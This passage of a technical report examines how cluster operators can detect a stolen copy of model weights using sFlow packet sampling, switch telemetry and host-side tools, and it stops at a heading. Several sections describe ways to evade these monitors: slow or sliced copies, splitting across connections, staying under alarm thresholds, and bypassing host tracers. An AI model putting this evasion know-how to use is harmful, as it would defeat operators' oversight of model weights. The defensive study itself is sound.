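Without samples, an InfiniBand operator must infer who sent data to whom from port totals, logs and occasional packet captures. Sampling may still be possible elsewhere in the cluster. NVIDIA's Rubin design uses InfiniBand only between GPUs, so sFlow can sample traffic on the Ethernet networks that carry checkpoints and connect the cluster to the outside world.

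### Packet spraying

sFlow can still observe a transfer when the network sprays its packets, because the leaf switch can sample A's packets at the port facing A, before distributing them over the uplinks. Samples taken further along the path are also usable, because each packet carries a full set of headers.

As with port totals, adding up the estimates from every switch on the path would count the same data up to three times, so 2 TB could become about 6 TB. Using only samples from ports that face machines avoids this.

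With a multiplane adapter, the default sampling ratio depends on the speed of each link. If an 800 Gb/s adapter uses four 200 Gb/s links, Cumulus Linux samples 1 in 200,000 packets on each. The 2 TB copy then produces about 2,440 samples, four times as many as on a single 800 Gb/s port.

If the adapter itself sprays packets by changing the UDP source port, software that treats each port number as a separate flow will record one transfer as many small flows. Grouping packets by IP addresses and destination queue pair keeps the transfer together.

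### Encryption

Encryption hides different parts of a packet depending on where it takes place:

| Protection | Addresses in the sample | Queue pair and operation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights encrypted before sending | Both machines | Readable |
| MACsec on each link | Both machines | Readable |
| IPsec, transport mode | Both machines | Hidden |
| IPsec, tunnel mode | The two tunnel endpoints | Hidden |

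MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic between neighboring devices, so each switch has to decrypt a packet to route it by IP address. sFlow samples packets after the routing decision, so the samples should be readable even though an optical tap on the cable would capture only encrypted data. The exception is when the sending and receiving machines use MACsec directly with each other and the switches between them have no key.

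IPsec normally encrypts everything after the IP header, including the UDP port and the BTH. In transport mode, a collector can still estimate that 2 TB went from A to B, but it can't tell whether the traffic was RDMA. In tunnel mode, the visible addresses may belong to gateways that serve many machines. An operator can then look for samples from the unencrypted side of the gateway.

### Ultra Ethernet

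Ultra Ethernet, a newer set of standards from an industry consortium, has its own RDMA transport for AI clusters. This transport doesn't use InfiniBand's headers (see the networking blog nwktimes, 2025), so its packets have no BTH for a RoCE decoder to read. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* date from July 2026.

Arista's slide deck *Ultra Ethernet* (2025) gives the new packet layout. The Ethernet and IP headers stay where they were. Either a UDP header or a short "entropy" header that helps spread packets over different paths comes next, followed by an optional security header. The next headers belong to the packet delivery sublayer (PDS), which handles reliable delivery, and the semantic sublayer (SES), which describes the operation.

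A decoder can't find this traffic by filtering on RoCE's UDP port, and some packets have no UDP header. It also can't read the SES header at fixed positions. According to nwktimes, a field in the PDS header determines which SES format follows, and in the standard format a start-of-message bit changes which fields are present. A collector that ignores this bit could mistake one field for another.

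Packet delivery contexts, which Herbert (2025) describes as lightweight connections, also replace queue pairs. They are short-lived, according to a reference page also titled *Ultra Ethernet*. One long copy might therefore use several contexts, and a collector that groups samples by context could report it as several smaller transfers.

If the operator turns on Ultra Ethernet's own encryption, the PDS and SES headers will probably be unreadable because they come after the security header. The IP addresses and packet length don't come after it, so a collector can still estimate how much data one IP address sent to another.

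## How accurately samples measure a transfer

A collector that receives 610 samples of traffic from machine A to machine B can estimate that A sent about 2 TB. The true amount may be up to about 8% higher or lower, because the switch picks packets at random. An estimate from only three samples is hardly better than a guess.

### From samples to bytes

Suppose A sends m packets through a port that samples an average of 1 packet in N. The port selects each packet independently with probability 1/N, so the number of samples, c, follows a binomial distribution with mean m/N and variance (m/N)(1 − 1/N). When N is large, the variance is close to m/N, so c typically differs from its mean by about √(m/N).

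The natural estimate of m is c × N packets. This estimate is correct on average, and its typical relative error is √(m/N) divided by m/N, or 1/√(m/N). The investigator doesn't know m, but c is usually close to m/N, so the relative error is about 1/√c. With a few dozen samples or more, the distribution is close to a bell curve, and 95% of results fall within 1.96 times the typical error. In percent:

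95% error ≈ 196 × √(1/c)

Phaal and Panchen, in *Packet Sampling Basics*, derive the same formula. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

A full-size RoCE packet has a 4,096-byte payload, so at NVIDIA's default sampling rate of 1 in 800,000 packets for 800 Gb/s ports, each sample represents 3.28 GB. A 1 TB transfer is 244 million packets and gives about 305 samples, for an error of 11%. Reducing the error to 5% would require 1,537 samples, or a 5 TB transfer, and reducing it to 1% would require 126 TB.

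The formula doesn't work for very few samples. For three samples it gives an error of 113%, so the range would include negative transfer sizes. An exact calculation gives a 95% range of 2 to 29 GB for three samples, and 0.08 to 18 GB for one.

For small transfers, it's more useful to know the chance of getting any samples at all. The switch skips a packet with probability 1 − 1/N and skips all m of them with probability (1 − 1/N)^m, so:

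chance of at least one sample = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^m

A 10 GB transfer has 2.44 million packets and produces three samples on average, but it has a 5% chance of producing none. A 1 GB transfer has only a 26% chance of producing at least one sample.

The same expression gives an upper limit on the traffic the switch may have missed. If there are no samples, the investigator can find the number of packets, m, that would have only a 5% chance of producing none. Solving (1 − 1/N)^m = 0.05 gives m ≈ 3N. At a sampling rate of 1 in 800,000, that is 2.4 million packets, or 9.8 GB.

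The table compares three sampling ratios: NVIDIA's default, one that keeps a fully loaded switch under NVIDIA's cap, and Arista's normal limit. Each cell gives the average number of samples, followed by the 95% error or, when the average is very low, the chance of getting at least one sample.

| Data moved | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 0.3 (26% chance of any) | 2.4 (91% chance of any) | 15 (±51%) |
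| 10 GB | 3.1 (95% chance of any) | 24 (±40%) | 149 (±16%) |
| 100 GB | 31 (±35%) | 244 (±13%) | 1,490 (±5.1%) |
| 1 TB | 305 (±11%) | 2,441 (±4.0%) | 14,901 (±1.6%) |
| 10 TB | 3,052 (±3.5%) | 24,414 (±1.3%) | 149,012 (±0.5%) |
| 95% upper limit if there are no samples | 9.8 GB | 1.2 GB | 0.2 GB |

### Getting more from the same samples

The port counter gives the exact total number of packets, which can make the estimate much more accurate. In an example from Phaal and Panchen, a switch forwards 1,000,000 packets and takes 2,500 samples, of which 1,000 are voice traffic. The estimate is therefore 400,000 voice packets. Its error is 4.8%, rather than the 6.2% given by the simple formula, because only the voice traffic's share of the total is uncertain. Knowing the total multiplies the error by √(1 − c/n), where c is the number of voice samples and n is the number of samples from all traffic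 on the port.

An exact packet count for the port improves the estimate most when one transfer makes up most of the port's traffic. In the 8,192-GPU example, a port that sends a 2 TB copy at full speed also sends about 44 GB of training traffic in the same minute. The collector would receive about 610 samples of the copy and 13 of the training traffic. The samples alone give the size of the copy to within 7.9%, and adding the packet count narrows this to 1.1%.

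Sequence numbers can give an even more accurate measurement if the whole copy uses one connection. They count the packets between samples, so only the packets before the first sample and after the last are unknown, an average of 800,000 at each end. Adding 1.6 million packets to the measured span should give the size of a 2 TB copy to within about 12 GB, or 0.6%. Each extra connection adds two more unknown ends, so with a few hundred connections this method is no better than counting samples.

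### Fast and slow copies

None of these formulas includes time, so the 2 TB copy produces about 610 samples whether it takes 20 seconds, ten hours or 30 days. Sachs and Raz (2025) write in *VPC Flow Logs* that the accuracy of Google Cloud's sampled traffic records also depends on the number of packets and the sampling ratio, not on how long the transfer takes.

A thief therefore gains nothing by slowing down if the operator keeps every sample and adds them up over the whole period. But many alarms count samples over short windows. A ten-hour copy produces about one sample per minute, so an alarm that needs more than ten per minute would miss it. Deleting old samples also helps a slow thief. If the collector keeps samples for seven days, it never holds more than about 142 samples of a 30-day copy, which add up to 470 GB.

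Smaller packets produce more samples. With 1,024-byte payloads, a terabyte takes four times as many packets as with 4,096-byte payloads and produces about 1,220 samples. RoCE limits payloads to 4,096 bytes, so a thief can't use larger packets to reduce the number of samples further.

### When selection isn't random

The formulas assume that the switch picks packets at random. According to *Revisiting the Issues On Netflow Sample and Export Performance* (2007), nearly all routers at the time took every Nth packet instead. This may not affect estimates of the packet rate, but it can severely distort other statistics.

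The distortion can be extreme when training traffic is repetitive. Suppose a port sends exactly 1.6 million packets per training step, always in the same order. A switch that samples every 800,000th packet then samples the same two positions in every step. After a day of ten-second steps, the collector has 17,280 samples, and the formula gives an error of 1.5%. But the switch has sampled only two positions, 8,640 times each, so a flow that always uses other positions produces no samples.

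sFlow's random gaps prevent this. Phaal and Lavine explain that even small random changes are enough, as long as every number in the chosen range is possible. A generator that produces only even numbers is unsuitable. If packets from two flows alternated on a port, all the samples would come from one flow.

### When samples go missing

A switch may select a packet and then lose the sample. Hilliard (2022), in *pointers in getting sflow up*, warns of two bottlenecks: a hardware limit on the samples that pass from the switch chip to the processor, and the processor itself.

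IPng's *VPP with sFlow* (2024) shows that multiplying samples by the sampling rate can greatly undercount packets when samples are lost. In a load test, IPng ran a prototype sampler for a software router on 10 Gb/s ports, set to sample 1 in 100 packets. One port handled 287 million packets and another 411 million. The sample queues overflowed, and exactly 1,776,800 samples from each port got through. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of 178 million packets for each port, which is 38% too low for the first and 57% too low for the second. The estimates are also identical, although the second port handled 43% more packets.

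IPng deliberately used a very short queue and an unusually high sampling rate, so a production switch should lose far fewer samples. The logged counts show that the sampler also selected too few packets, about 1 in 135 instead of 1 in 100, which would make the estimates 26% too low even if no samples were lost.

A collector can correct both errors by calculating the real ratio from the running packet total in each sample. On a Cumulus Linux switch with 64 fully loaded ports, a setting of 1 in 16,384 would produce about 94,000 samples per second. The cap would let through only 16,384 of them, so the real ratio would be about 1 in 94,000. The estimates would still be correct on average, but their accuracy would be close to that shown in the middle column of the table.

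This correction assumes that the losses affect all traffic equally. Suppose half of an hour's packets pass during overloads, when the switch loses half its samples, and it loses none at other times. The collector receives 75% of the samples, so it divides every estimate by 0.75. If A's copy happened entirely during the overloads, only 50% of its samples arrived, and the collector estimates the 2 TB copy at 1.33 TB. Recalculating the ratio every few seconds would largely prevent this error.

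A count of lost samples also helps, and the software version that IPng (2025) describes keeps one. In ALAXALA's samples this count is always zero, which complies with the sFlow standard's rule that switches report zero if they can't detect losses.

### Unequal packets and double counting

Bytes are harder to estimate than packets if packet sizes vary. Zseby, Hirsch and Claise (2008), in *Packet Sampling for Flow Accounting*, derive the variance for this case. For a flow that makes up a small share of the traffic, it leads to the formula that Sachs and Raz use:

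95% error for bytes ≈ 196 × √((1 + CV²)/c)

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the packet sizes divided by their average. Data packets in a bulk RDMA transfer are nearly all the same size, so CV is close to zero and the earlier formula still holds.

The packet formula understates the error for bytes when the samples mix data packets with acknowledgements. If a collector has 1,220 samples of traffic between two machines, and half of them are acknowledgements of under 100 bytes, the formula gives an error of 5.6%. But the coefficient of variation (CV) of the packet sizes is about 0.97, so the error for bytes is 7.8%, almost the same as for the 610 data packets alone.

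Counting the same traffic at several switches can cause a much larger error. Even one switch can count traffic twice, because some products sample packets both entering and leaving the switch (Panchen, 2007, *Comparison between sampled SFlow and Interface-Statistic*).

The extra samples make the estimate more accurate if the operator knows the route. Three switches along it choose packets independently, so together they provide about 1,830 samples of the 2 TB copy. Averaging their three estimates reduces the error from 7.9% to 4.6%. This doesn't work with trajectory sampling, which *Measurement-based Resource Allocation and Control in Data Centers* (2024) describes, because every switch selects the same packets. The repeated samples show a packet's path but add no information about volume.

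### Transfers split across many connections

The new flow records for RoCE can identify individual queue pairs, or will if vendors adopt the fields that Lin and Zhang propose. Measuring each queue pair separately makes it easy to split a large transfer into pieces too small to measure. If a thief divides the 2 TB copy equally among 1,000 queue pairs, each one produces 0.61 samples on average. About 543 of them produce no samples, 331 produce exactly one, and the rest produce two or more.

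The total is still about 610 samples, so adding up the records by IP address gives the same 8% error. But if the collector discards flows with a single sample to save space, only about 280 samples remain, and the copy appears to be 0.9 TB.

Records with a single sample are common. In a thread on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, one operator tried sampling ratios of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500, and both produced flow records of one packet each. The operator then reached the router's limit on exported records. At a ratio of 1 in 800,000, a collector that discards such records as noise would lose most of the evidence about small transfers.

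### How well sampling has worked in tests

Several groups have compared traffic samples with a complete record or a known amount of traffic. *Observations on Cisco sampled NetFlow* (2005) compares a router's sampled output with complete packet traces from the same router and concludes that the sampling worked correctly.

Zseby and colleagues examined how many flows sampling can measure accurately. They simulated sampling 5% of the packets in real traffic from three networks. For one trace from New Zealand, they repeated the sampling 1,000 times with each of three methods. Random sampling measured only 72 of the 79,383 flows to within 5% at 95% confidence, and none to within 1%. Picking one random packet from each block of packets also measured 72 flows to within 5%, while taking packets at fixed intervals measured 83. The results for random sampling were close to the theoretical predictions.

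These numbers look poor because most of the flows were tiny. Accuracy was acceptable only for flows with many packets, and a copy of model weights has hundreds of millions of them. The experiment supports using samples to measure a bulk transfer, but not to account for every small exchange in a cluster.

In a 2017 test by the monitoring company Kentik, described in *Accuracy in Low-Volume NetFlow Sampling*, Meehan sent a transfer of about 560 packets per second through a router that was forwarding 20 million per second and sampling 1 in 10,000. The estimate was 547 packets per second, only 2% too low, but that was partly luck. The transfer produced about 200 samples per hour, so an estimate based on one hour would have an error of 14%. An error as small as Meehan's would be expected only after about a day and a half of sampling.

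*Impact of Packet Sampling on Link Dimensioning* (Schmidt, Sadre and colleagues, 2015) tested whether samples can show short bursts. The study compared three sampling methods, including sFlow's, on 284 traces of 15 minutes each, with more than 11 billion packets from six locations. The choice of method made little difference. Over intervals of one second, the sampled traffic closely followed the real traffic. Over intervals of one millisecond, it showed false bursts where several samples fell close together by chance.

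sFlow makes the timing worse because samples in the same datagram share one timestamp. Schmidt and colleagues found that this created further false bursts. Samples can therefore measure a 20-second copy, but they can't time the bursts of a collective, which may last 100 microseconds.

Some errors don't shrink with more samples. An operator on NANOG compared sFlow with NetFlow, Cisco's system for flow records, over periods as long as weeks. The two agreed to within 0.5%, but both measured about 3% less traffic than the port counters. The operator attributed the gap to broadcast traffic that the routers had left out of the records.

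Leinen (2012), in *Real world sflow vs netflow?*, suggested another cause: NetFlow counts bytes from the IP header onward, so it leaves out the Ethernet header. The Ethernet header and checksum take up 18 bytes, which is 3% of a 600-byte packet but only 0.4% of a full-size RoCE packet. According to Panchen, an sFlow collector can avoid the problem because each sample includes the Ethernet header.

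All of these tests used ordinary internet traffic, and none used a ratio near 1 in 800,000. The mathematics should be the same for RoCE, but the switch might not behave as configured. An operator can check the switch by sending 2 TB of harmless data between two machines. The number of samples should fall between 562 and 659 in 95% of such tests. If only 400 arrive, the switch is probably losing samples or using a different ratio.

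### "Some", "how much" and "nothing else"

Samples support three different claims about A and B to very different degrees.

**Some traffic passed from A to B.** A single sample is enough to show this. A thief can fake the source address in the packets, but the sample also records the port where the packet entered the switch, and that port can be traced to A's cable. Slides from a 2002 IETF meeting recommend sampling to show that an unusual event happened, and filtering or hashing to find out more about it.

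One sample is very weak evidence of a transfer's size, though. A legitimate exchange of 1,000 packets has a 0.1% chance of producing a sample. A cluster with thousands of machines has many such exchanges, so some samples will come from connections that carried only a few megabytes.

To claim that A sent about 2 TB to B, an operator needs enough samples for a useful margin of error and has to rule out lost samples and double counting. With 610 samples, the 95% range is about 1.84 to 2.16 TB. An operator who checks many ports needs a stricter standard than 95%. Among 8,192 ports with normal traffic, about 410 will fall outside their 95% ranges by chance, and if each one raised an alarm, operators would start to ignore alarms.

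No number of samples can prove that **A sent nothing else**. Even if there are no samples from A to machines outside its job, A may still have sent them up to 9.8 GB. That is only 0.5% of the 2 TB model, but it is enough to hold all the weights of a 4.9-billion-parameter model at two bytes each.

The limit applies to the combined traffic of all those machines over the whole period for which the operator has samples. It can also cover the entire cluster. If none of the 8,192 ports produced a sample addressed outside the job for a month, they probably sent less than 9.8 GB of such traffic in total that month.

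But the operator has to choose the group before looking at the samples. Suppose a thief takes one 3.9 GB slice from each of 512 GPUs. Each slice has a 30% chance of producing no samples, so about 155 GPUs will appear to have sent nothing. An operator who clears those GPUs one by one would overlook about 600 GB of stolen data, even though the other GPUs' samples reveal the theft.

Extra data is harder to rule out between machines that normally communicate. If A sends all its training traffic to B, it sends 26.4 TB in ten hours, which produces about 8,060 samples and an error of 2.2%. The estimate could therefore be off by nearly 600 GB in either direction, and a smaller theft could go unnoticed. The port counter is a better check because it gives the exact total A sent, and A can't have sent B more than that through the port.

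## High-frequency switch telemetry

High-frequency telemetry (HFT) can time the bursts of a training job. Packet samples and ordinary port counters can measure a large copy but can't time these bursts. In HFT, the switch or adapter reads its own counters every 100 microseconds to about 10 milliseconds, the range that Khashab and colleagues use to define the term. The readings don't contain addresses, but they show how the traffic changes over time.

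Switches offer several kinds of fast telemetry:

| Form | What the switch measures | What the operator receives | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streamed readings | Bytes and packets at a port | One value per interval, with the time | NVIDIA Spectrum-4 and later |
| Histograms | Bytes, queue length or delay, about once per microsecond | Ten totals per histogram, without exact times | Mostly Spectrum-2 and later |
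| Queue depth | Data waiting at a port | Streamed readings or a histogram | Spectrum-4 and later for streaming, all Spectrum chips for output-queue histograms |
| Drop notices | Packets that the switch discards | Packet header and reason | Depends on the chip and its software |
| In-band telemetry | Selected packets as they cross the network | Path and delay of each packet | Chips that can add data to passing packets |

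### Readings every 100 microseconds

NVIDIA's *High Frequency Telemetry* describes how a switch running Cumulus Linux can stream counter readings to a collector or save them in a file. The operator chooses the ports, a sampling interval from 100 to 12,750 microseconds (5,000 by default) and up to five counters: bytes and packets in each direction, and the data waiting in the output queues.

HFT doesn't work on ports with eight lanes, the parallel channels that make up a fast link. All 64 main ports on a Spectrum-4 switch have eight lanes, so the operator has to split them, for example into two 400 Gb/s ports each. A two-plane network like NVIDIA's B300 design needs no further splitting because it already has 400 Gb/s links. On other networks, it is hard to turn HFT on during an incident because splitting a port interrupts its link.

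In the 8,192-GPU example, each GPU sends 7.3 GB per ten-second step to average the gradients. If it sends all of this at full speed, the burst lasts 73 milliseconds. At the shortest interval, the operator gets about 730 high readings followed by nearly ten seconds close to zero. A 2 TB copy changes this pattern in different ways:

- **From one GPU at full speed.** The port sends for at least 20 seconds without a pause.
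- **From one GPU, spread evenly over ten hours.** The port sends about 1.4 extra packets per reading, even in the pauses when it should be almost silent.
- **One slice from each of 512 GPUs.** Each port sends for an extra 39 milliseconds. If this comes directly after a training burst, the burst is 53% longer than usual, while the port's total for that minute rises by only 9%.

An attacker can make the slow copy harder to detect by sending a little of the stolen data at the end of every burst. Spreading the copy over ten hours this way lengthens each burst by 5.6 milliseconds, or 7.6%, and leaves the rest of each pause free of traffic. The more regular the job's traffic, the easier the longer bursts are to detect.

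Fine timing can also help match senders to receivers. Suppose machines A and B are sending data while C and D are receiving it. If A's traffic stops for a millisecond and D's incoming traffic stops almost immediately after, A is probably sending to D. Repeated matches strengthen the evidence. The method works poorly for traffic that starts and stops with a training job, because thousands of ports then have nearly the same pattern.

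Comparing readings from different switches requires accurate clocks. NVIDIA recommends the Precision Time Protocol (PTP) over the more common Network Time Protocol (NTP). In an example from Elbakoury and Sharma's *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026), a message takes 50 microseconds to arrive, but the receiver's clock is 250 microseconds behind, so the message appears to arrive before it was sent. In their test on five machines using NTP, this happened in 45% of 100,000 probes. They put PTP's typical error within a cluster at 50 to 100 nanoseconds, far less than any HFT interval.

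### Why operators don't record everything

According to NVIDIA, reading one counter on one port every 100 microseconds produces about 90 MB in 10 seconds. The table scales this up to a Spectrum-4 switch with 128 ports of 400 Gb/s, recording bytes in both directions:

| Recording | Per second | Per hour | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counter on one port, every 100 microseconds | 9 MB | 32 GB | 778 GB |
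| Two counters on 128 ports, every 100 microseconds | 2.3 GB | 8.3 TB | 199 TB |
| Two counters on 128 ports, every 5 milliseconds | 46 MB | 166 GB | 4 TB |

Each reading takes up about 900 bytes in storage, although the counter value needs only eight. NVIDIA recommends compressing the data on the collector, but the switch still has to send it there first. If the readings are the same size on the network, the switch in the second row needs about 18 Gb/s for telemetry alone, while a switch's management port often runs at 1 Gb/s.

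A binary format reduces the volume of data. *High frequency telemetry high level design* (Gan and Cui, 2025) proposes one for SONiC, an open-source operating system for Ethernet switches. SONiC's older method, in which a program requests the counters from the switch chip, takes too long on switches with hundreds of ports. In the new design, the chip maker's driver sends the readings without waiting for requests. At eight bytes per reading, the switch in the second row would produce about 1.8 TB a day instead of 199 TB.

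Even so, an operator can easily request too much telemetry. In an example by Gan and Cui, a switch reads 30 counters on each of 64 ports every 10 microseconds and produces 12.3 Gb/s of telemetry. A network of 10,000 such switches would produce 123 Tb/s, more than the fastest current switch chip can forward.

Cumulus Linux also limits how long HFT can run. A streaming session lasts at most an hour, after which the operator has to turn the export off and on again. A script could do this, but the recording might have a gap each time. When the switch saves readings to a file instead, it can run only one collection job at a time, and the job may start two or three seconds late. A reboot deletes the data unless the operator has uploaded it elsewhere.

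These limits make HFT better suited to investigating a few suspicious ports than to watching the whole cluster. If an ordinary counter triggers an alert during a ten-hour copy, the operator has plenty of time to start an HFT session, but a 20-second copy will probably finish before the session starts.

An intruder who can change the switch's settings could also interrupt a recording. In the first phase of Gan and Cui's design, any change to the telemetry settings interrupts the stream and starts a new one. The operator should therefore compare gaps in the readings with the switch's configuration log.

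The name "high-frequency" may mislead InfiniBand operators. NVIDIA's *High-Frequency (Primary) Telemetry Fields* lists the main counters that UFM collects, but by default UFM reads them only every 30 seconds. That interval is 300,000 times as long as the shortest one on Cumulus Linux.

### Histograms inside the switch chip

A histogram keeps some of this detail in much less space. According to NVIDIA's *ASIC Monitoring*, a Spectrum chip takes a measurement every 1,024 nanoseconds by default and counts it in one of ten ranges, or bins. If the switch reads the bins once per second, it reduces nearly a million measurements to ten numbers. At eight bytes per number, histograms for 128 ports take up less than 1 GB a day, so an operator can collect them continuously.

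The chip can make histograms of bytes or packets sent and received, of queue lengths, and of the time packets spend in the switch. Each port can have histograms for up to two kinds of counter. The operator can export either the new counts from each period or a running total. The running total is better for security because if a message is lost, later ones still include its measurements.

The bin sizes determine which traffic levels an operator can tell apart. In NVIDIA's example, the top bin starts at 13,248 bytes. An 800 Gb/s port can carry 102,400 bytes in 1,024 nanoseconds, so everything above 13% of full speed goes into the same bin. Operators monitoring training traffic need wider bins to distinguish a port at full speed from one at half speed.

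The narrow bins could be good at revealing a slow copy. A 2 TB copy spread evenly over ten hours sends about 13,600 full-size packets per second. During a pause in training, each packet would usually be the only one in its measurement. That measurement would fall into the bin for 4,032 to 5,567 bytes, which should otherwise be nearly empty. If the thief sends the same data in short bursts at full speed, the measurements fall into the top bin with those from the training traffic.

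A histogram doesn't record the order of events. One half-second burst and 500 bursts of one millisecond can produce the same ten totals.

### Queues, dropped packets and paths

A queue forms when a switch receives more data for a port than the port can send. If 512 GPUs send their slices of the weights to one machine at the same time, the queue at that machine's port grows until the senders slow down. Each GPU can then send only about 0.2 GB/s, and the port runs at full capacity for at least 20 seconds. This congestion points to the machine where someone is gathering the weights. However, training also causes queues, and a thief can avoid them by sending more slowly. NVIDIA's Cumulus Linux 5.15 added a command for viewing congestion events on individual ports.

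Khashab and colleagues report that packet loss is rare in a healthy Spectrum-X network and usually occurs only during failures. Even one drop notice that lists an access rule as the reason is therefore worth reading.

During a failure, though, many notices can arrive. In a test by Khashab and colleagues, an adapter took just under three milliseconds to move its traffic away from a failed 200 Gb/s link. The link could lose up to 18,000 full-size packets in that time. Sorting the notices by reason helps the operator avoid overlooking a blocked packet.

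In-band telemetry follows individual packets through the network. The first switch adds a small header to a selected packet, and each switch along the way can add its identity, the time and the length of its queue. The last switch removes this information and sends it to a collector. The IETF's *Network Telemetry Framework* (2021) lists one version, in-situ OAM, and SONiC has a design for another, in-band network telemetry.

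High-frequency switch telemetry is mainly used to find delays. Dell Technologies' *Introduction to packet-level network telemetry* gives the example of packets that take unusually long to travel between two servers when it is unclear which link is responsible. Dell's version of SONiC can track the path and delay of individual flows on standard switch chips, according to the company's *Visibility with advanced telemetry*.

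On a network that sprays packets, in-band telemetry can show which path each selected packet took. That could help an investigator check whether data crossed a particular switch, or find where a packet with a false source address entered the network. It adds little to a size estimate, because sampled headers already show the sender and receiver. Adding telemetry data to every packet would use bandwidth and produce more reports than a collector could handle.

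The evidence for using in-band telemetry in large training clusters is still thin. Elbakoury and Sharma propose using it to correct for differences in delay between paths. Their figure of 99.1% accuracy in tracing delays to their cause on a 2,048-machine RoCE cluster is illustrative and was not measured on such a cluster.

### Slow machines and a background process

Khashab and colleagues at NVIDIA described in May 2026 what they learned from more than two years of running Spectrum-X networks. Histograms taken every microsecond show the usual pattern of a collective, in which healthy ports either send at full speed or sit idle. A slow machine, or straggler, can't fill its port, so the port's speed varies between these two levels.

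This makes stragglers easy to find even when the network isn't the cause. A port used to steal data during a collective might instead show no pauses, because the training data and stolen data would together keep it at full speed while the other GPUs wait longer for the training data.

While setting up a cluster, the team noticed occasional drops in training performance. HFT readings taken during the collectives showed brief, sharp dips in bandwidth, which led them to an unwanted background process that periodically used up the machine's resources. The dips disappeared after they stopped it. The port still didn't reach full speed, so they checked the training software's settings and found a mistake there.

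NVIDIA describes a similar investigation on its Israel-1 supercomputer, where a language-model job had irregular drops in bandwidth. Counters on the adapters showed many retransmissions, and counters on the switches showed errors on one spine port. Bandwidth recovered after engineers disabled that port.

Of these cases, the background process most resembles an intrusion, because network data exposed software that nobody wanted on the machine. But it was noticeable only because it slowed training. A thief who copies data with RDMA needs very little processor time and can wait until the network is idle. On a port that is busy 30% of the time, the idle time in three ten-second training steps is enough to send 2 TB.

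### Monitors in the adapter and the training software

Adapters can also take fast readings. In an example in NVIDIA's developer documentation, the adapter takes a reading every 100 microseconds and software collects the readings every 500 milliseconds. The adapter's buffer could lose some if it can't hold the 5,000 readings taken between collections. NVIDIA's telemetry service for adapters and hosts can save its data to files, but this is off by default.

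Other tools measure traffic in the communication software. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes VCCL, a modified version of NVIDIA's NCCL, the library most training jobs use for collectives. VCCL records when the software submits each send request to the adapter and when the adapter reports that the send has finished. It then averages the speed over eight messages, which lets it track changes at a scale of about 10 microseconds.

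VCCL reports a network problem when speed falls by more than half compared with recent operations of the same kind and, at the same time, the amount of unsent data exceeds twice its recent maximum. Zhang and colleagues tested this rule in four situations. It raised no alarm during a normal collective or when they stopped one on purpose, but it did when they added competing network traffic. When they overloaded the GPU instead, speed dropped but unsent data didn't build up, so VCCL correctly reported no network problem.

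The test with competing traffic is relevant to theft because copying stolen data also competes with training for the port. If the two share the port's bandwidth equally, training slows by exactly half, just short of VCCL's threshold. A thief could stay below the threshold by using less than half of the bandwidth or by copying between collectives.

VCCL as a whole runs on clusters of up to 24,000 GPUs. Turning on the monitor raised processor use from 9.3% to 21.1% and memory use from 1.7% to 2.1%. This overhead may be acceptable on machines whose processors are mostly idle.

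*SigmaTrace* (Baydamirli and Unat, 2026) records individual RDMA operations, whichever communication library a program uses. It can also record operations that a GPU starts without involving the CPU. Normally the GPU notifies the network adapter by writing to a memory address called a doorbell. SigmaTrace gives the GPU a different address, records what it writes there and forwards it to the adapter.

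SigmaTrace has three modes. Baydamirli and Unat measured how much each slowed down an all-reduce on up to 128 GPUs, and how much data it produced on all 128:

| Mode | What it records | Slowdown with 1 MB of data | Slowdown with 128 MB | Size of recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | Total data between each pair of endpoints | Under 1.5% | Under 2% | 3.5 MB |
| Simple | Most operations, with times | Under 1.5% | Under 2% | 1.7 to 11 GB |
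| Full | All supported operations | 8–13% | Under 2% | 13 to 81 GB |

Recording operations started by GPUs adds more overhead. It slowed a graph-search program by 11.5%, and individual operations took 22 to 46% longer in a stress test.

The aggregate mode produces a table of how much data each machine sent to every other, which port counters can't provide. Baydamirli and Unat used it on four machines running DeepSeek-V3. One machine sent 15.9 GB to another and received 12.3 GB back, and the busiest machine sent 2.13 times as much in total as the least busy. For security, an operator could compare this table with the switch's byte totals. If the switch received 2 TB more from a machine than SigmaTrace recorded, some other program probably sent the difference.

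That comparison matters because SigmaTrace covers only the programs it runs with. It inserts itself when a program loads its communication libraries, so a thief can avoid it by starting a separate program without it or by building the libraries into that program. VCCL likewise measures only traffic that goes through VCCL. Someone who controls the machine can also tamper with either tool, as with any monitor on the host.

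### Testing whether it can catch a thief

Khashab and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Baydamirli and Unat all studied faults or performance. A fault usually slows a job down, which gives its owner a reason to investigate, whereas theft during idle periods may not slow anything down. Engineers can also confirm the cause of a fault by fixing it and checking whether the speed recovers.

To show that fast telemetry can detect intruders, researchers would have to copy data in known ways on a cluster running real jobs. They should test a full-speed copy, a slow copy and a copy taken in slices from many GPUs. The people reading the telemetry shouldn't know when the copies happen. Researchers should report the share of copies these people find. Comparing the results with port counters on the same traffic would show whether the faster readings are worth collecting.

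The false alarm rate is just as important. The 8,192 ports in the example run for about 1.4 million port-hours a week, so a detector that wrongly flags one port-hour in 10,000 would raise about 138 false alarms a week. A useful test would therefore last for weeks and include restarts, checkpoints, hardware failures and new jobs, all of which change the traffic pattern without any theft.

The testers also need to try to avoid detection. If they know that an alarm goes off only when training slows by more than half, they can limit the copy to a tenth of the port's speed. A 2 TB copy would still finish in 200 seconds.

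## Linking traffic to machines and jobs

Port counters and fast telemetry contain no addresses. To learn who sent data to whom, an operator has to connect byte totals to machines, and machines to the jobs they were running. The operator can try to work out the flows from the totals on many links, or calculate what each job should have sent and compare that with the measured totals.

### A machine's own port

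The cable between a machine and its leaf switch carries only that machine's traffic, so if the switch port receives 2 TB, the machine sent 2 TB. A record of the cabling shows which machine is connected to the port. The log of the scheduler, the program that assigns machines to jobs, shows which job the machine was assigned to at the time.

The times of traffic readings and job records have to match closely. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a training cloud run by Alibaba, where customers' programs run in containers (isolated software environments). More than half of the containers last less than an hour, and at peak times the cloud creates about 2,000 per minute. A counter reading that covers five minutes can therefore include traffic from the end of one customer's job and the start of another's.

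The machine's partners are still unknown, and the operator needs readings from other links to narrow them down.

### Solving for the flows

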